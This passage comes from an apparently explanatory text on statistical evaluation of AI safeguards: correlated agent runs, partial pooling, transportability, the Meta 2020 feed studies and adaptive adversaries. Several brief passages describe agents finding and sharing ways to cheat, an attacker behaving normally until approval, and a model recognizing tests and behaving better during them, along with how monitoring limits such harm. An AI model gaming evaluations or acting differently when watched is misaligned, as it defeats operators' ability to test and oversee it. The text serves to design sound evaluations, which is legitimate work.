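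Those 700 agents had been sharing information and coordinating their work, so they should not be counted as having made 700 separate decisions to attack. If the outcomes of 1,200 runs have an average correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 1,199 × 0.1, or about 121. The runs then provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and an operator that ignored the correlation would report confidence intervals eleven times too narrow.

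Dependence between runs also weakens evidence that a harm is rare. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent runs without a harm would put the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If those runs held only as much information as 30 independent ones, the bound would be roughly 1 in 10.

Communication between agents, like shared memory, can bias a comparison between two safeguards. If agents under one safeguard find a way to cheat and tell agents under the other, the two failure rates may be similar even if the second safeguard makes agents much less likely to find the cheat on their own.

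One way to check for correlation is to compare batches of runs on the same tasks. If runs are independent and fail 10% of the time, the number of failures in batches of 100 should have a variance of at most about 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. A variance of 27 would suggest a design effect of at least 3, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02. Communication between runs could cause this, but so could a server fault that affected some batches. A variance near 9 doesn't prove that runs are isolated either, since communication might raise the failure rate equally in every batch.

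The operator can test for contact between runs by executing some randomly chosen runs with no other agent active on the same infrastructure. If agents behave differently when others are running, the runs are not isolated, or the load on the system is affecting them. This test could miss rare behavior, so the operator should also inspect network and storage records for contact. Where it can't rule out contact, it should assign each batch of runs to one safeguard, run the batches on separate infrastructure, and count each batch as a single unit.

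## When does a result from one context hold in another?

A safeguard can work differently for two completely separate groups of users. Suppose the operator in the two-setting example launches a third product, a voice assistant, and has to choose between block and review for it. The operator has precise estimates of the effect of review minus block in its other products, which are −10 harms per 10,000 requests in the chat app and +3 at the help desk. A short trial in the voice assistant gives an estimate of −20 with a standard error of 15. About 2,700 requests per arm would give that precision, with 11 harms under block and 5 under review. These figures are all invented.

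The operator could use one estimate for every context. It would then apply the average of the two known effects, −3.5, and ignore what it saw in the voice assistant. It could also keep a separate estimate for each context. That gives −20 for the voice assistant, but the 95% interval runs from −49 to +9. The third option, partial pooling, is a weighted average of the two:

pooled estimate = *w* × (the context's own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (average of the other contexts), with *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

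Here σ is the standard error of the context's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of true effects across contexts. The voice assistant's own estimate is typically off by about σ because of chance, and the average of other contexts is typically off by about τ because contexts differ. The formula weights each source by the inverse of its squared typical error.

If the operator assumes a spread of 10, the weight is 100/(100 + 225), or about 0.31. The pooled estimate is 0.31 × (−20) + 0.69 × (−3.5), or about −8.6, with a standard error of about 8, compared with 15 for the separate estimate. If review is worthwhile only when it prevents at least 10 harms per 10,000 requests, the operator would use review based on the separate estimate but not based on the pooled one. With ten times as much data from the voice assistant, the weight would rise to 0.82, and the operator would rely mostly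 on the new product's own results.

### Two contexts are too few to learn the spread

The pooled estimate depends heavily on τ, and the operator has little evidence about it. The two known effects are 13 apart, so their standard deviation is about 9. But if true effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 4 to about 290.

| Assumed spread between contexts (invented figures) | Weight on the voice assistant's own estimate | Pooled estimate |
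|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | −4.6 |
| 10 | 31% | −8.6 |
| 30 | 80% | −16.7 |
| 290 | 99.7% | −20.0 |

The assumed value of 10 is therefore a judgement, and the operator should check whether its decision changes under other plausible values. With ten contexts and the same observed standard deviation, the range would narrow to between 6 and 17. The average of −3.5 is also uncertain because it comes from only two products. Allowing for this uncertainty moves the pooled estimate from −8.6 to about −10.

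Partial pooling also treats the voice assistant as no more similar to one product than to the other. If the assistant's users can easily rephrase a refused request, it is probably more like the chat app. Pulling the estimate towards −10 instead of −3.5 would then give about −13. To choose well between these values, the operator needs to know why the effects differ.

### Differences that reweighting can correct

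Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers may carry an experimental result over to a population where they can only observe. They call this transportability. In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can reweight the results:

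effect in the new context = Σ_z (trial effect in group *z*) × (share of group *z* in the new context)

Suppose half of the risky requests in the chat app concern scams, and that review's effect is −16 per 10,000 on those and −4 on the rest, which averages to −10. The operator then launches the app in a second country, where 80% of risky requests concern scams. The predicted effect there is 0.8 × (−16) + 0.2 × (−4) = −13.6. To make this prediction, the operator only needs to count requests by topic in the second country, which it can do without randomising anyone.

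Reweighting fails when the same group label describes different kinds of people in the two places. Pearl and Bareinboim's second example replaces age with language skill, which is related to age but has no effect on how people respond to the treatment. If skill levels differ between the cities, the residents may differ in age, or they may be the same age but have learned the language earlier in one city. The average effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged if the ages are the same but may not if they differ, and data on language skill alone are not enough to determine which is true.

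Reweighting by account age could mislead the chat app's operator in the same way. Suppose the effect is −16 for new accounts and −4 for older ones because attackers often open new accounts, and each group sends half of the risky requests. In the second country, new accounts send 80% of the requests, but only because the app has just launched there. Reweighting would again predict −13.6, but if the mix of attackers and ordinary users is the same as at home, the true effect is still −10.

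A related mistake is to reweight by something that the safeguard changes, such as the number of retries. The operator would need to know how often people in the second country retry under each safeguard, not just how often they retry today. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a different formula for such cases, which requires further assumptions about why the populations differ.

They record these assumptions in a selection diagram. Its arrows show which variables affect which, and extra nodes point to every variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. If one of these nodes points directly to the outcome, people in the same group may respond differently in the two places, and the simple formula no longer applies. This would happen if the second country's moderators did not speak its users' language well. It also happens with the chat app and the help desk, because their users react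 differently to a refusal. Reweighting the chat app's results by topic can only give an effect between −16 and −4, so it could not have predicted the +3 at the help desk.

### The 2020 study of Facebook's feed

A product can also change enough over time to become a different context. The best-documented dispute about this concerns *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study of Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers gave a random group of consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual feed ranked by an algorithm.

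*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. The feed had no significant effect on polarization, knowledge of the news or political participation.

However, the control group's algorithm changed during the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures to limit false claims of election fraud. Using separate data on which news links people viewed, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from early November 2020 to early March 2021. They argue that readers could wrongly credit Facebook's ordinary algorithm with a reduction that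 came partly from the emergency measures.

The public knows little about most of these measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Some reduced the reach of low-quality news publishers or of users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Meta withdrew several in late November or December and restored them after the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The control condition may therefore have changed more than once before the trial ended.

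According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the researchers replied that their results compare the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. They agreed that readers should not apply the results to other versions of the algorithm, noted that the original paper had warned about this, and said their overall conclusions stood. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research partnerships with Meta, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The project's independent observer said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

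The trial fairly compares what the two groups actually received, as its authors argue. Both groups used Facebook over the same dates, so the emergency measures are not a confounder. The critics are also right that the result describes a mixture of the ordinary and emergency algorithms, and that readers cannot learn from a general warning how much the mixture matters.

Even given Bagchi and colleagues' findings, the ordinary algorithm may still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. In the trial, the share was 40.9% lower with the algorithm. If the emergency measures reduced the algorithm's share by 24% on every day of the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithm's share without them would have been 0.591/0.76, or 78%, of the chronological feed's. That is 22% lower. If the measures applied only from 3 November, it would have been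 about 32% lower. These estimates are rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge in election falsehoods may have distorted the 24% figure.

The same thing could happen in the chat app. Suppose that halfway through the trial, the operator responds to a wave of attacks by adding a filter that prevents half the harms in both arms. The rates fall from 40 and 30 to 20 and 15, and review's effect shrinks from −10 to −5. The full trial would show an average effect of −7.5, which is wrong for both periods. An operator that logs the date of every change can estimate the two effects separately, although each estimate will be less precise.

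### Short trials and lasting effects

The length of a trial also limits what it can show. Cunningham (2023) reviewed three of the Meta experiments, including the one on chronological feeds, and noted that each changed affective polarization, or hostility towards the other party, by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers surveyed people after about six weeks on average, and the experiments changed each participant's feed but not their friends' feeds. Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments measure. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization in the US, because polarization was already rising before social media existed and has not risen consistently in other countries.

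An effect may also depend on what people experienced before the trial. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), nearly 5,000 X users spent about seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned feed. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among those already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect.

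Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since nobody had randomised which feed people used before the trial. In either case, if an operator removes a safeguard and sees no change, adding it elsewhere could still have an effect. Moderators may have learned from using the safeguard, and users may have stopped trying requests that it used to catch.

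Sometimes the safeguard that was tested no longer exists. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, tested the removal of posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), this cut exposure to such sources by about 70% but had no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes. The control group had again been using Facebook with the emergency measures in place. Meta has since ended third-party fact-checking in the US, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention "is no longer possible" there.

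The usual way to learn whether an old result still holds is to repeat the study. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger argues that nobody can do this for the Meta collaboration, partly because the company's circumstances have changed so much. Operators testing their own safeguards, by contrast, can run another trial.

### Opponents who respond to the test

Ordinary users do not usually change their behavior because a trial has ended, but attackers might. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyzes the worst case, in which an attacker behaves normally until the operator approves a system and attacks afterwards. Before approval, the operator's observations follow exactly the same probabilities as they would with no attacker, so no statistical test can distinguish the two situations, however many requests it covers.

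If the operator then stops checking, the opponent can cause an expected number of extra harms of at least

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − γ)

where *H* is the number of requests after approval, *v* is the harm rate during an attack, and *p* is the ordinary harm rate. The test approves a system that nobody is attacking with probability at least 1 − γ. Suppose the help desk's ordinary rate is 5 per 10,000, an attack would raise it to 25, and the test approves an unattacked system 95% of the time. Over a year of 120,000 requests, the opponent could cause 120,000 × 0.0020 × 0.95 = 228 extra harms.

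The formula does not include the length of the test. A longer test gives a more precise estimate of the rate of harm during the test, but the opponent will cause harm at a different rate later. The rule of three has the same limitation, because its bound applies only to later requests that carry the same risk as those in the test.

The result holds only if the opponent can imitate normal behavior, knows when approval happens and keeps its access to the system, and if the operator cannot withdraw approval. Keeping the approval date secret may not be enough, because in one of Singh's simulations a language model inferred it from unreliable clues. The mathematics does not show how often real attackers wait in this way, and many would have no reason to. But a similar gap between tests and use could arise without an outside attacker if the model recognizes tests and behaves better during them.

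Continued monitoring that can stop the system changes the result. In Singh's simulated banking tasks, an opponent caused an average of 12 violations in 24 tasks without monitoring and 3.81 with it. Part of that reduction came from the monitor stopping the system after it had completed only about 12 tasks on average. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without attacks.

Singh also proves a limit on the extra harm under monitoring that grows roughly with √*H* instead of *H*. For harms as rare as the help desk's, this limit is far too loose to be useful. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, it allows more than 5,000 extra harms in the year. The monitor would usually allow far fewer. If an attack suddenly raised the rate from 5 to 25, the monitor would typically stop the system after about 5,000 requests, or two weeks, and about 10 extra harms. An attacker who raised the rate only slightly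 could continue for much longer, and harms that appear late would delay the alarm.

### Reusing a result or running a new trial

The strongest reason to apply a result to a new context is a tested explanation of why the safeguard works. Review may work better than blocking in the chat app because users can reword refused requests. If so, the operator can use its existing logs to check how often people in a new product retry after a refusal. Few retries would be a warning that the new product is more like the help desk. The case for reusing the result is stronger if the trial included every important group in the new product, the model, safeguard and moderators' workload are the same, and several other contexts have shown similar effects. Even then, the operator should start with a small release and keep separate safety limits for the new product.

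*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that each study specify the population, tasks, setting and AI system to which its findings apply, and what further evidence would justify extending them. It is best to write this down before the trial, when nobody yet has a favorable result to stretch. The operator can also agree in advance on what will trigger a new comparison:

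- The provider replaces the model, or the operator changes the safeguard or the moderators' guidelines.
- The product reaches users, languages or tasks that the trial did not include.
- Another protection that was active during the trial ends, such as an emergency filter or a fact-checking programme.
- People begin sharing a way around the safeguard.
- The harm rate leaves its expected range. With review in place, the chat app expects 30 harms a month, and chance alone would produce 45 or more in fewer than 1% of months.

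A rise in harm does not show that the operator chose the wrong safeguard, because attacks may have increased under both safeguards. The chat app could keep a comparison group by leaving a random 5% of requests on block, which would cause about 6 extra harms a year. After a year, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend about 16 per 10,000 on either side of the estimate, so the comparison could reveal a large reversal but could not confirm that the effect is still −10 per 10,000.

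The operator also cannot repeat an eleven-month trial after every model update. It can run a shorter one and combine the new estimate with the old one by partial pooling, treating each model version as a context. The spread τ then describes how much the effect tends to shift between versions. The operator would have to guess τ for the first few updates, and could then estimate it from its own results.
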